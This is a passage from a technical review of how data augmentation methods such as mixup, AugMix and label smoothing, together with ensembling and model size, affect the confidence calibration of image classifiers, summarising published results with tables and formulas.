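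These improvements are modest, and the one on CIFAR-100 may be even smaller, because another table in the paper gives an ECE of 4.7% for a mixup network with exactly the same accuracy. Label smoothing raised ECE here, although it usually lowered ECE in the paper's other experiments. On CIFAR-10, it probably did so by making the network underconfident, since the training labels assigned the true class a probability of 90% and the network was right 95.5% of the time.

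Mixup also kept networks from overfitting in very long runs. After 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, training loss was close to zero without mixup but stayed well above zero with it, and the mixup networks' ECE showed no upward trend. This fits the overfitting explanation but doesn't separate it from the effect of soft labels, which alone would keep the loss above zero.

To separate the effect of the labels from that of the images, Thulasidasan and colleagues blended images as in full mixup but gave each blend the hard label of whichever image had the larger share. A blend of 70% dog and 30% cat was labeled "dog". Across several datasets and networks, this version did not bring the calibration benefit of full mixup, which implies that much of that benefit comes from the soft labels.

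One reason is that mixed labels penalize large margins. With the label 0.7 dog and 0.3 cat, a two-class network's loss is lowest at a margin of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, and rises beyond that. With the hard label "dog", the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Blending the images alone therefore doesn't stop the margins from growing, as long as the network can tell which image has the larger share.

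According to the paper's abstract, the typical overconfidence of neural networks is likely a consequence of hard labels. In the conclusion, hard labels are only one likely contributor, and the ablation supports this more cautious claim. In 2026, Valdenegro-Toro still describes mixup as a form of label smoothing that varies from one example to the next.

However, the ablation tested an unusual kind of hard-label augmentation. Labeling an image that is 55% dog and 45% cat as certainly a dog teaches the network to be confident about ambiguous images. Mirroring a picture of a dog leaves its label clearly correct, so the experiment doesn't show that label-preserving augmentation is useless for calibration.

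Manifold Mixup, which blends a network's internal representations, did not help consistently either. An 18-layer ResNet trained with it had an ECE of 22% on CIFAR-100 after 200 epochs and 6% after 2,000.

Thulasidasan and colleagues also give a reason to prefer mixup to temperature scaling when inputs are unfamiliar. They trained a network on STL-10 and tested whether its confidence could distinguish STL-10 images from images of classes it had never seen. They measured how often a random familiar image got higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing would score 50%. The network scored 81% with ordinary training, 83% with mixup and 56% with temperature scaling. When the unfamiliar inputs were random noise, the scores were 73%, 96% and 54%. This was one network on one training set, but it shows that a correction fitted to familiar data can fail on unfamiliar data.

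### Augmentation that keeps hard labels

AugMix varies the training images but keeps the labels hard, so it helps test whether image variation improves calibration without soft labels, though it also adds a consistency term to the loss. Hendrycks and colleagues measured calibration on clean CIFAR-10 test images and on copies with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths. They removed operations that resemble these corruptions, such as brightness and contrast changes, from both AugMix and AutoAugment so that the networks would not train on the test distortions.

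The table shows averages over four networks, all of which also used crops and flips.

| Added augmentation | Clean error | Clean RMS calibration error | Corrupted error | Corrupted RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4% | 5.7% | 29.0% | 23.0% |
| Cutout | 4.9% | 4.7% | 30.2% | 22.5% |
| AutoAugment | 5.0% | 4.6% | 26.0% | 17.4% |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 3.6% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| CutMix | 5.0% | 4.2% | 30.3% | 19.6% |
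| Mixup | 5.2% | 13.9% | 23.5% | 11.4% |

AugMix had the lowest calibration error on both clean and corrupted images. On clean images, its accuracy was only 0.3 percentage points above the baseline, so most of the improvement in calibration must have come from a change in confidence. On corrupted images, accuracy rose by 16.5 points and calibration error fell by 14.5. The gain in accuracy could explain that whole fall, because an overconfident network becomes better calibrated if its accuracy rises closer to its confidence.

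Part of AugMix's benefit may come from the extra loss term. Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method with and without that term, but reported only error rates, not calibration error. Cutout and AutoAugment test hard-label augmentation more directly because they change only the images. Both lowered calibration error on average, though not in every network. On clean images, Cutout lowered the Wide ResNet's calibration error from 6.8% to 3.8% but raised ResNeXt's from 3.0% to 4.4%. ResNeXt was the best-calibrated network to begin with, and AugMix left its calibration error at 3.0%.

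Mixup more than doubled the calibration error on clean images and halved it on corrupted ones. Underconfidence would produce this pattern, because confidence that is too low for clean images can be about right for corrupted ones, which the network classifies less accurately.

AugMix also did well on ImageNet. As the corruptions grew stronger, a 50-layer ResNet made more mistakes, but its calibration error stayed roughly level.

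### Turning crops and flips on and off

Most baselines already include crops and flips, so comparisons with those baselines can't isolate the effect of these operations. In *On-manifold Adversarial Data Augmentation Improves Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), Patel, Beluch and colleagues trained networks with and without crops and flips. The networks ranged from a DenseNet with 0.8 million parameters to a Wide ResNet with 36.5 million, and each result is an average of five runs. Their calibration measure resembles ECE but puts the same number of predictions in every bin.

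Crops and flips improved accuracy for every training method tested. Their effect on calibration was strong but inconsistent, and some combinations made it much worse. On CIFAR-100, these were crops and flips with mixup on the DenseNet, and with Manifold Mixup on the Wide ResNet. These were the smallest and largest networks in the study, so the harm didn't steadily rise or fall with capacity. Combining two forms of regularisation may have made the networks underconfident, but the calibration measure doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence.

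Patel and colleagues kept the version of each network with the best accuracy on held-out images, which often meant stopping before the end of training. They suggest this is why some of their networks trained without augmentation were already fairly well calibrated. So their comparison probably understates how much augmentation can improve calibration in a network trained to the end.

### Hard and soft labels on the same images

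Patel and colleagues' main proposal was OMADA, which trains on artificial images that are hard to classify. A generative network learns to turn numerical codes into realistic images. OMADA then starts from the code of a real image and moves it step by step towards another class, which produces images that share features of both classes. A classifier that takes the codes as input supplies soft labels for these images. The generated images replace half of each training batch.

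To test the effect of the labels separately, they kept the images and replaced each soft label with a hard label for its most probable class. On CIFAR-10, without crops and flips, the DenseNet's calibration error was 3.2% with ordinary training, 1.4% with soft labels and 0.6% with hard ones. For the Wide ResNet, the figures were 3.4%, 2.1% and 1.7%. Hard labels gave better calibration than soft ones but lower accuracy.

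So new images can improve calibration without soft labels, although the mixup ablation might seem to rule this out. The results may differ because many of OMADA's images are not very ambiguous, so hard labels suit them well enough. Consistent with this, hard labels were slightly worse than soft ones in both networks in a variant that favoured the most ambiguous images.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?*, made a similar comparison with everyday augmentation. They used a version of RandAugment that applies one random operation at a random strength, and argued that a heavily distorted image shouldn't keep a label of 100%. Their method, AutoLabel, learns a separate label for each type and strength of distortion. After every epoch, it applies the same distortion to held-out images and updates the true class's share of the label, $\tilde{y}$:

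$$\tilde{y}_{\text{new}} = \tilde{y}_{\text{old}} - \eta \cdot \text{ECE} \cdot \text{sign}(\text{conf} - \text{acc}),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. If the network is overconfident on the distorted images, the share goes down, and if it is underconfident, the share goes up. The share can't fall below the network's accuracy on those images.

The table shows their results for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100. The confidence columns are estimated by adding ECE to accuracy. These estimates are exact if the network is overconfident in every bin and too high otherwise.

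| Training | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | Clean confidence | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted ECE | Corrupted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.5% | 6.1% | 85.6% | 52.0% | 17.6% | 69.6% |
| Augmented, hard labels | 82.0% | 4.1% | 86.1% | 63.0% | 13.0% | 76.0% |
| Augmented, label smoothing | 82.2% | 2.4% | 84.6% | 63.6% | 8.2% | 71.8% |
| Augmented, AutoLabel | 82.7% | 1.9% | 84.6% | 64.8% | 5.6% | 70.4% |

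Augmentation with hard labels lowered ECE on clean images by 2.0 points, and softening the labels with AutoLabel lowered it by another 2.2. Augmentation with hard labels seems to have helped by making the network more accurate without making it less confident. On corrupted images, confidence rose by about six points, but accuracy rose by eleven. Softening the labels then reduced confidence while accuracy rose slightly.

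In this experiment, hard-label augmentation reduced overconfidence only by raising accuracy, whereas under the proposed explanation, augmentation should make networks less confident. AugMix's results on clean CIFAR-10 images were different, but its extra loss term may have been responsible.

Adversarial training can instead increase calibration error. It trains a network on images with tiny changes chosen to cause mistakes, and normally keeps their labels hard. In Qin and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-100, it reduced clean accuracy from 79.5% to 71.5%. Estimated confidence fell by less, so ECE rose from 6.1% to 8.0%. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that adversarial training worsened calibration on clean images.

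Softer labels made less difference on the full ImageNet dataset, where they lowered ECE from 2.0% to 1.0%. When Qin and colleagues trained on smaller portions of ImageNet, AutoLabel kept ECE low on clean test images, but networks trained on augmented images with hard labels became much worse calibrated. Augmentation with hard labels therefore didn't make up for the missing data.

### Medical images and vein recognition

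Medical datasets are often small, so overfitting should be a greater danger. Rao, Lee and Aalami (2023), in *Studying the Impact of Augmentations on Medical Confidence Calibration*, trained ResNets with 50 and 101 layers to sort skin photographs, chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and lung CT scans into two classes each. CutMix lowered ECE relative to the baseline in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and network, mixup in six and Cutout in four. Rao and colleagues suggest that Cutout may erase the part of the image that shows the disease.

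In their results with Cutout, which keeps labels hard, ECE and accuracy moved in opposite directions in all eight cases, four with higher accuracy and four with lower. With mixup and CutMix, which soften them, this happened in 12 of 16 cases, and in the other four both fell. One would expect this if soft labels lower confidence directly, while hard-label augmentation affects ECE mainly through accuracy.

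The individual results are noisy, since the paper gives one figure per setting and the CT test set had only about 160 images. On MRI scans, all three methods raised the 101-layer network's ECE from 27% to between 35% and 38%. Size had no consistent effect on ECE in the unaugmented networks either. The larger ResNet's ECE was higher on X-rays and CT scans but lower on skin photographs and MRI scans.

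May, Caton and Dondio (2026), in *Impact of Data Augmentation on Confidence Calibration in Melanoma Classification*, compared two label-mixing augmentation methods with two label-preserving ones. They fine-tuned EfficientNet-B0 and the larger EfficientNet-B2, both pretrained on ImageNet, on a dataset of 33,126 skin images, and augmented only a random part of the training data.

| Augmentation | ECE, EfficientNet-B0 | ECE, EfficientNet-B2 |
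|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00% | 2.07% |
| CutMix | 2.63% | 1.79% |
| Mixup | 2.54% | 1.98% |
| RandAugment | 2.05% | 1.79% |
| TrivialAugment | 1.79% | 1.68% |

All four methods lowered ECE in both networks. The label-preserving methods did at least as well as the mixing ones, so the improvement did not require soft labels. It also did not require better separation of the classes. TrivialAugment barely changed B0's score for ranking melanomas above harmless moles, from 0.881 to 0.880, and RandAugment lowered it to 0.866.

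The larger network started out better calibrated and improved less, whereas a simple capacity explanation predicts the opposite. But the comparison covers only two pretrained networks and reports no spread over repeated runs. If accuracy was around 95% on the test set of about 3,300 images, its standard error was about 0.4 percentage points, as large as B2's biggest improvement. B0's improvements of 2.4 to 3.2 points are harder to attribute to chance.

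The study's ECE values are also hard to interpret. Only about one image in 56 showed a melanoma, so ECE mostly reflects predictions on harmless moles. The training loss adjusted the class scores to compensate for the rarity of melanoma, which can distort the probabilities whether or not the network overfits. May and colleagues don't report whether their networks were overconfident or underconfident.

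Label-preserving methods also did better in a comparison on vein images, which some security systems use to identify people. *AGVBench* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 augmentation and label-softening methods and compared calibration for an 18-layer ResNet on one set of palm images. AutoAugment had an ECE of 1.9%, and KeepAugment, which protects the most informative parts of an image, had 2.3%. Both were better than no augmentation, while every mixup-based method was worse.

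Mixup raised accuracy there from 71.5% to 95.3%, so low accuracy can't explain its poor calibration. Li and colleagues describe many of the mixing methods as overconfident, but a network with 95.3% accuracy can be overconfident by at most 4.7 percentage points on average. Any larger average gap between confidence and accuracy would have to be underconfidence.

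## When augmentation makes networks underconfident (2020 onwards)

An ensemble classifies an input by averaging the probabilities predicted by several networks. Ensembles usually improve accuracy and often improve calibration. Mixup can also improve calibration, but Wen, Jerfel and colleagues found in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration* (2020) that using the two together often makes calibration worse.

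Suppose a network is 90% accurate and makes every prediction at 95% confidence, so its ECE is 5 points. Mixup might lower its confidence to 90%, which would bring ECE to zero. Averaging its predictions with those of other networks might do the same. But if each method lowers confidence by 5 points, using both lowers it to 85%. ECE is then 5 points again, this time because the predictions are underconfident. If averaging also raises accuracy to 92%, ECE rises to 7 points.

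ECE alone can't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but temperature scaling can. With two classes, lowering 95% confidence to 90% takes a temperature of about 1.34, and raising 85% to 90% takes about 0.79. A fitted temperature below 1 is therefore a sign of underconfidence.

### Why the two effects add up

Wen and colleagues trained Wide ResNets with strong mixup ($\alpha = 1$) and combined them in several ways. The table shows two of these: ensembles of four independently trained networks, and BatchEnsemble, in which four members share most of their weights. Wen and colleagues propose CAMixup as a correction.

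| Ensemble | Mixing | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent networks | None | 96.7% | 0.8% | 82.7% | 2.1% |
| Independent networks | Mixup | 97.1% | 6.2% | 83.9% | 9.4% |
| Independent networks | CAMixup | 97.0% | 1.9% | 83.7% | 5.2% |
| BatchEnsemble | None | 96.2% | 1.8% | 81.9% | 2.8% |
| BatchEnsemble | Mixup | 97.0% | 6.4% | 83.1% | 9.7% |
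| BatchEnsemble | CAMixup | 96.9% | 1.2% | 83.0% | 2.3% |

On the two CIFAR datasets, mixup raised accuracy in both kinds of ensemble but also raised ECE by 4.6 to 7.3 points. Reliability diagrams for CIFAR-100 show that mixup made even a single network underconfident, and that a BatchEnsemble trained with it was more underconfident still. On ImageNet, however, mixup made almost no difference to a BatchEnsemble's calibration. ECE was 2.0% without mixup, 2.1% with it and 1.5% with CAMixup.

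An ensemble averages its members' predicted probabilities, so its confidence is never higher than their average confidence, and it is lower whenever they predict different classes. For example, suppose one network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and "cat" 0.1, while another gives "dog" 0.3 and "cat" 0.7. Their average confidence is 0.8, but the ensemble predicts "dog" with a confidence of only 0.6.

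Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derived the size of a similar effect for two-class problems. Let $y$ be 1 or 0 depending on the true class, and let $p$ be the probability that a network gives to class 1. They define

$$D(p) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - p)^2\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[p(1 - p)\bigr].$$

The first term is the network's average squared error, and the second is what that error would be if its probabilities were correct. $D$ is zero for a calibrated network, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. For the average of two networks with probabilities $p$ and $q$,

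$$D\!\left(\frac{p + q}{2}\right) = \frac{D(p) + D(q)}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p - q)^2\bigr].$$

The last term lowers $D$ whenever the networks differ. Averaging two calibrated networks therefore produces an underconfident ensemble unless their probabilities are identical. Averaging helps if the networks are overconfident, but mixup's soft labels may already have removed their overconfidence or made them underconfident. Wen and colleagues found that label smoothing also harmed the calibration of ensembles, especially when it moved 20% or more of each label to other classes.

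CAMixup applies mixup only to classes on which the network is overconfident. After each epoch, it compares confidence with accuracy for every class on held-out images. It uses mixup for a class in the next epoch only if confidence is at least as high as accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it used mixup for cats and dogs in more than 80% of epochs, but for cars and ships in less than 10%. This corrected BatchEnsemble's calibration and lowered its accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. It only partly corrected the calibration of ensembles of independent networks, which remained worse calibrated than those trained without mixup.

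Wen and colleagues argue that AugMix avoids the problem because it keeps labels hard. On CIFAR-10, AugMix lowered the independent ensemble's ECE from 0.8% to 0.6%. But on CIFAR-100 it raised ECE from 2.1% to 5.1%, which doesn't fit that argument well.

Stickland and Murray (2020), in *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration*, also kept labels hard, but gave each member of a BatchEnsemble a different strength of augmentation. In every comparison on corrupted images, this lowered ECE relative to giving all members the same distribution of augmented images, though sometimes only slightly. With AugMix operations, ECE fell from 4.4% to 4.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 10.7% to 10.2% on CIFAR-100. With small adversarial changes to the images, it fell by about one point on both. Results on clean images were less consistent. This pattern would make sense if varied augmentation makes the members disagree more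 and so lowers the ensemble's confidence, since networks tend to be more overconfident on corrupted images.

### Small training sets

Rahaman and Thiery tested the effect of scarce data by training 18-layer ResNets on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Standard augmentation here means label-preserving changes such as rotations, shifts and brightness adjustments.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
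| One network, no augmentation | 49.9% | 23.4% |
| One network, standard augmentation | 63.7% | 20.7% |
| One network, standard augmentation and mixup | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| 30 networks, standard augmentation and mixup | 70.7% | 13.9% |
| 30 networks, temperature scaling after averaging | 69.9% | 3.3% |

Standard augmentation raised accuracy by 14 points but lowered ECE by less than three. If the networks were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was about 73% without augmentation and 84% with it. Augmentation therefore seems to have made them more confident, and ECE fell only because accuracy rose more than confidence did. Mixup, by contrast, raised accuracy by less than three points and brought average confidence down to 73% or lower.

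Averaging the predictions of 30 networks trained with mixup doubled ECE. In a similar set of runs, ECE was 7.3% for one network, 12.4% for four and 13.9% for fifteen, so most of the increase had appeared by four networks. The ensemble still had a better NLL than a single network, so its probabilities were more useful overall even though they were too low.

Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging the networks' predictions, then fitting one temperature to the average. In all their experiments, the best temperature was below 1, which confirms that the ensembles were underconfident. The order matters even without mixup. On the full CIFAR-100 dataset, networks scaled separately had an ECE of 2.1%, but their average had an ECE of 13.2%. More than half of that gap arose because the ensemble was 7.6 points more accurate than its members, and the rest presumably came from lower confidence. Scaling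 after averaging gave an ECE of 3.4%.

### Mixup lowers confidence even when it isn't too high

Maroñas, Ramos and Paredes (2020), in *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks*, tested mixup in single networks on five datasets, including photographs of 200 bird species and 196 car models. The table gives averages over several types of network.

| Dataset | ECE without mixup | ECE with mixup | Error rate with mixup |
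|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 11.6% | 3.7% | 20.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.4% | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| Birds | 2.4% | 14.2% | 20.4% |
| Cars | 2.1% | 18.1% | 13.3% |
| House numbers | 1.9% | 5.0% | 3.6% |

Mixup helped only on CIFAR-100, where ordinary training had left a large calibration error. On CIFAR-10 and the car and house-number datasets, ECE with mixup was higher than the error rate, so the networks must have been underconfident on at least some predictions.

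Maroñas and colleagues argue that mixup makes confidence change smoothly between training examples regardless of how the classes overlap. They suggest that a linear change in confidence happens to suit CIFAR-100. A simpler explanation is that only the CIFAR-100 networks had much overconfidence to remove.

*RegMixup* (Pinto, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports fitted temperatures, which show the direction of the error more clearly. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the best temperature was 1.32 after ordinary training and 0.73 after mixup, but the calibration error before scaling was almost the same, at 2.3% and 2.2%. (Their measure, like that of Patel and colleagues, uses equally filled bins.) Mixup had turned overconfidence into underconfidence of about the same size, as in the example of the network with 90% accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the temperature fell only from 1.33 to 1.09, so mixup left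 the network slightly overconfident, and calibration error fell from 5.3% to 3.6%.

These results weaken one argument for the overfitting explanation. Mixup can make a well-calibrated network badly underconfident, but it should barely change that network's confidence if it works by removing the cause of overconfidence. It may improve calibration in overconfident networks just because it lowers confidence by about the right amount, as a temperature above 1 would. Mixup may also reduce overfitting, but a fall in ECE doesn't show that it has. Some current image models are already underconfident, and lowering their confidence further makes their calibration worse.

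Rahaman and Thiery also found that mixup lowered confidence overall, but that confidence still fell too slowly as test images became less like the training images. They measured how far each CIFAR-10 test image was from the nearest of the 1,000 training images, using features that a separate network had learned without labels. At every mixup strength they tried, confidence rose relative to accuracy as this distance grew, especially when mixup was weak.

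### Whether temperature scaling can repair the damage

Mixup seems to do more than shift confidence too far, because temperature scaling should easily correct such a shift. *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared mixup with ordinary training in 48 settings, using four ResNets, four datasets and three strengths of mixup. Before temperature scaling, mixup gave the lower ECE in 29 settings. After scaling, it did so in only seven and tied in two.

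On CIFAR-10 with $\alpha = 1$, mixup raised ECE from 3.3–4.0% to 10.5–12.1% before temperature scaling. After scaling, ECE was 0.65–0.83% without mixup and 0.76–0.94% with it. Across all comparisons, mixup raised ECE after scaling by at most 1.1 points. Temperature scaling therefore removes most of the miscalibration that mixup adds, but networks trained with mixup usually end up slightly worse calibrated.

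There are exceptions. With $\alpha = 0.1$, mixup still gave a lower ECE after scaling for all four networks on CIFAR-100. Pinto and colleagues also used weak mixup and found a lower calibration error after scaling for Wide ResNets on both CIFAR datasets and for a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet.

To explain the usual result, Wang and colleagues split mixup into two parts. The first moves every image and label part of the way towards the average of the whole training set, and the second adds random variation that averages to zero. With ten equally common classes and $\alpha = 1$, the first part changes the true class's share of the label from 1 to

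$$0.1 + 0.75 \times (1 - 0.1) = 0.775,$$

and gives each other class 0.025. This is label smoothing. They then tested variants of mixup that change only the images or only the labels. The table shows how each changed ECE after temperature scaling, in percentage points relative to ordinary training and averaged over networks. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Variant | Labels | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
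|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixup, $\alpha = 1$ | Soft | +0.36 | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.51 |
| Mix labels only | Soft | +0.55 | +0.78 | +1.56 | +1.14 |
| Mix images only | Hard | −0.16 | −0.21 | −0.53 | +0.27 |
| Mix images within a class | Hard | −0.21 | −0.11 | −0.69 | +0.13 |

Soft labels raised ECE on every dataset, and mixed images with hard labels lowered it on three of the four. In their label ablation, Thulasidasan and colleagues had instead found that soft labels provided much of the benefit. The two results are compatible if soft labels mainly lower confidence, which helps an overconfident network before temperature scaling but not after it. Mixed images seem to bring a small improvement that temperature scaling can't provide. However, the hard-label variants lost most of mixup's gain in accuracy.

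Temperature scaling might not correct all the error that soft labels cause. If training has made confidence too similar on easy and hard images, no single temperature can restore the difference. Pinto and colleagues found a related problem with unfamiliar images. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, then used the uncertainty of its predictions to distinguish CIFAR-10 test images from images of house numbers. The network scored 96.0% after ordinary training and 87.5% after mixup, compared with 50% for guessing. Thulasidasan and colleagues had found a small improvement from mixup in a similar test, so this effect also varies with the network and dataset.

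### Keeping mixed images without the underconfidence

Pinto and colleagues suggest that mixup makes networks underconfident partly because they almost never see an unmixed image during training. Their method, RegMixup, adds the ordinary loss on the original image:

$$\text{loss} = \text{NLL}(x_i, y_i) + \eta \, \text{NLL}(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}).$$

They set $\eta = 1$, which gives the two terms equal weight. The network then learns to make confident predictions on clear images and uncertain ones on mixed images. It can also tolerate much stronger mixing. The best $\alpha$ for accuracy was 10 or 20, compared with 0.3 for ordinary mixup on the CIFAR datasets. These higher values make most blends close to even.

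| Wide ResNet training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 calibration error | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1% | 2.3% | 81.6% | 5.3% |
| Mixup | 97.0% | 2.2% | 82.6% | 3.6% |
| RegMixup | 97.5% | 0.7% | 83.3% | 2.5% |

These are averages over five runs, before temperature scaling. RegMixup kept its advantage after scaling on both datasets, though on ImageNet it was slightly worse than mixup (1.4% compared with 1.3%). It also raised the score for recognising house numbers as unfamiliar to 96.7%. RegMixup's best temperatures were all above 1, so its networks were still a little overconfident.

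Stickland and Murray saw a similar benefit from including unaltered images when training ensembles with AugMix operations. When they skipped these operations for one image in eight, ECE on clean held-out images fell from 1.4% to 1.3% for CIFAR-10 and from 5.1% to 4.5% for CIFAR-100.

Maroñas and colleagues correct mixup with an extra loss term, the squared difference between average confidence and accuracy in each training batch. They usually compute it on the unmixed images. The term lowered the average ECE of mixup networks on all five datasets, and on cars it reduced ECE from 18.1% to 2.8%. Without mixup, it reduced ECE on CIFAR-100 only from 11.6% to 11.3%, because training accuracy was almost perfect and the term therefore rewarded near-total confidence. They then computed the term on images they had kept out of the main loss. The network learned to classify those images correctly instead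 of becoming less confident. This is some of the clearest evidence here that capacity can hinder calibration, since the network was flexible enough to reduce the penalty by fitting more data.

Wang and colleagues remove the soft labels. They blend the same two images twice in different proportions and pass both blends through the network. If the network's scores change linearly with the blend, algebra recovers the scores for each original image. When the first image makes up 0.8 of one blend, with scores $f_1$, and 0.2 of the other, with scores $f_2$, its own scores are $(4f_1 - f_2)/3$. Training then compares the recovered scores with the original hard labels. The version that separates the images at several layers improved average accuracy over ordinary training by 0.4 to 3.4 points on the four datasets. It also lowered ECE after temperature scaling, but by only 0.04 to 0.53 points.

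Luo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Hot Labels*, keep soft labels but try to make them more accurate. They argue that mixup fails because its overlapping images don't look like real photographs, so what a network learns about uncertainty from mixup doesn't apply to them. Their method uses a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. Starting from the same noise each time, the model generates a series of images that gradually change from one class to another, such as from a cat to a dog in roughly the same position.

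An image generated from a request for 60% dog and 40% cat doesn't necessarily look 60% like a dog. Luo and colleagues therefore estimate the label from the image itself, using features from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. They measure how far the image's features lie along the line from the average cat to the average dog. If this position is $\lambda_E$, the dog's share of the label is

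$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(\lambda_E - 1/2)}},$$

where $s$ controls how sharply the label changes. With $s = 10$, a position of 0.6 gives a label of 73% dog. They also replace the usual loss with squared error, because they argue that common losses fit sharp and soft labels unequally.

Luo and colleagues report better calibration than with earlier methods. Unlike mixup, their approach is meant to teach a network which images are ambiguous, which could correct overconfidence without lowering confidence everywhere. But both the images and the labels come from large pretrained models, so some of the improvement may come from their additional knowledge.

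## Larger models that are not overconfident (2021 onwards)

If capacity alone made networks overconfident, the largest image classifiers of the 2020s should be the most overconfident. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured calibration in 180 networks from 16 families. Networks in a family share a design and a training method and differ mainly in size. The largest network studied had 937 million parameters.

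The three most relevant families are Vision Transformers (ViTs), MLP-Mixer and BiT. ViTs cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. MLP-Mixer also works on patches, and neither uses convolutions, the small sliding filters that a ResNet is built from. BiT networks are ResNets, some very wide, that are first trained on a large image collection (pretraining) and then on the task of interest (fine-tuning). All three families were more accurate on ImageNet and better calibrated than AlexNet, a much older network. Large, accurate networks therefore don't have to be poorly calibrated, although the 2017 results had seemed to suggest otherwise.

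### Size within a family

Minderer and colleagues still found that, within most families, larger networks had a slightly higher ECE on ordinary ImageNet test images. The largest BiT network, which has 37 times as many parameters as the smallest, had an error rate 8 percentage points lower and an ECE 0.9 points higher. From a smaller to a larger ViT, error fell from 19.4% to 11.8% while ECE rose from 1.0% to 1.7%. But in one family, ResNeXt-WSL, whose networks learned from hashtags on social media images, the larger networks were both more accurate and better calibrated.

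These trends were hard to see until Minderer and colleagues applied temperature scaling. A network's average confidence depends on factors that vary between families, such as how long it trained and whether its labels were soft. The resulting error in average confidence can hide smaller effects of size or design. Scaling separated several families whose ECEs had overlapped, and made the trend with size visible within each family.

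Temperature scaling removes average overconfidence on data like the held-out data, so the remaining error must be of another kind, such as confidence that is too high on some images and too low on others. A higher ECE after scaling therefore doesn't show that the larger networks were more overconfident before scaling, which is what the capacity explanation predicts. Before scaling, most of the networks were only slightly overconfident on ordinary test images.

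The effect is also small compared with the error in measuring it. Minderer and colleagues sorted 40,000 test images into 100 bins of 400. With bins that small, a perfectly calibrated network with 80% accuracy would have a measured ECE of up to about 1.6% by chance alone. They show that this bias shrinks as accuracy rises, so it makes larger networks look better calibrated relative to smaller ones. Among BiT networks after scaling, whether the more accurate networks looked better or worse calibrated depended on the number of bins. Since the bias with 100 bins favours the larger networks, their small measured disadvantage is probably real.

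Any extra miscalibration in larger networks may not matter much in practice. Minderer and colleagues considered a user who can set aside a network's least confident predictions at a fixed cost for each, as a clinic might refer doubtful scans to a doctor. The largest BiT network had a lower total cost than the smallest unless the user set aside more than 70% of the predictions.

Under distribution shift, the size trend reversed. On ImageNet-C, a collection of artificially corrupted test images, calibration generally got worse as the corruption grew stronger, but more slowly in larger networks. At high strengths, the larger members of most families were better calibrated than the smaller ones, especially after temperature scaling. A likely reason is that larger networks also lost less accuracy, so their confidence didn't need to fall as far to match it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea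 that extra capacity goes into source-specific features, because a network that relied more on such features should degrade more when the images change.

### Three hundred million pretraining images

The newer networks may be well calibrated because they were trained on much more data. Minderer and colleagues tested this by comparing BiT networks pretrained on three datasets and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table gives ECE after temperature scaling for a network with 25.5 million parameters and another with 388 million.

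| Pretraining dataset | Images | ECE, smaller network | ECE, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 1.85% | 2.72% |
| ImageNet-21k | 12.8 million | 1.82% | 3.11% |
| JFT-300 | 300 million | 1.85% | 2.36% |

The largest dataset has about 230 times as many images as the smallest (the paper rounds this to 300). The smaller network's ECE hardly changed across the datasets, while the larger network's rose and then fell. These networks also differed in how long they pretrained, so Minderer and colleagues varied the amount of data and the length of training separately in further tests. The amount of data had no consistent effect. Longer pretraining made networks more accurate and slightly worse calibrated. In one case, error fell from 23.2% to 17.6% and ECE rose from 1.9% to 2.8%.

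This is only weak evidence against the view that capacity matters relative to the amount of data. All the networks finished their training on the same 1.3 million ImageNet images, where the larger ones had the same opportunity to overfit regardless of how much data they had seen before. Temperature scaling had also already removed the average overconfidence that overfitting would be expected to cause.

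Neither size nor pretraining explained the differences between families, so Minderer and colleagues suggest that architecture is a major factor, and in particular that networks without convolutions may be better calibrated. But the families also differ in their training methods, so this is still a guess, and later results on medical images suggest the opposite.

### Networks that are underconfident

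Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three newer networks with a ResNet, a ViT and a Swin Transformer on ImageNet. The newer networks were ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, and two transformers, BEiT and EVA. They were more accurate but had a higher ECE, and reliability diagrams showed that they were underconfident.

ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of images correctly and had an ECE of 9.4%. If it was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 77%. Temperature scaling cut its ECE to 1.6%, so nearly all the calibration error came from the overall scale of its logits. The ViT had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 3.8%, which scaling lowered to 2.1%. The versions of BEiT and ViT in this study are transformers of about the same size, yet only BEiT was underconfident, so size can't account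 for the contrast between older and newer networks.

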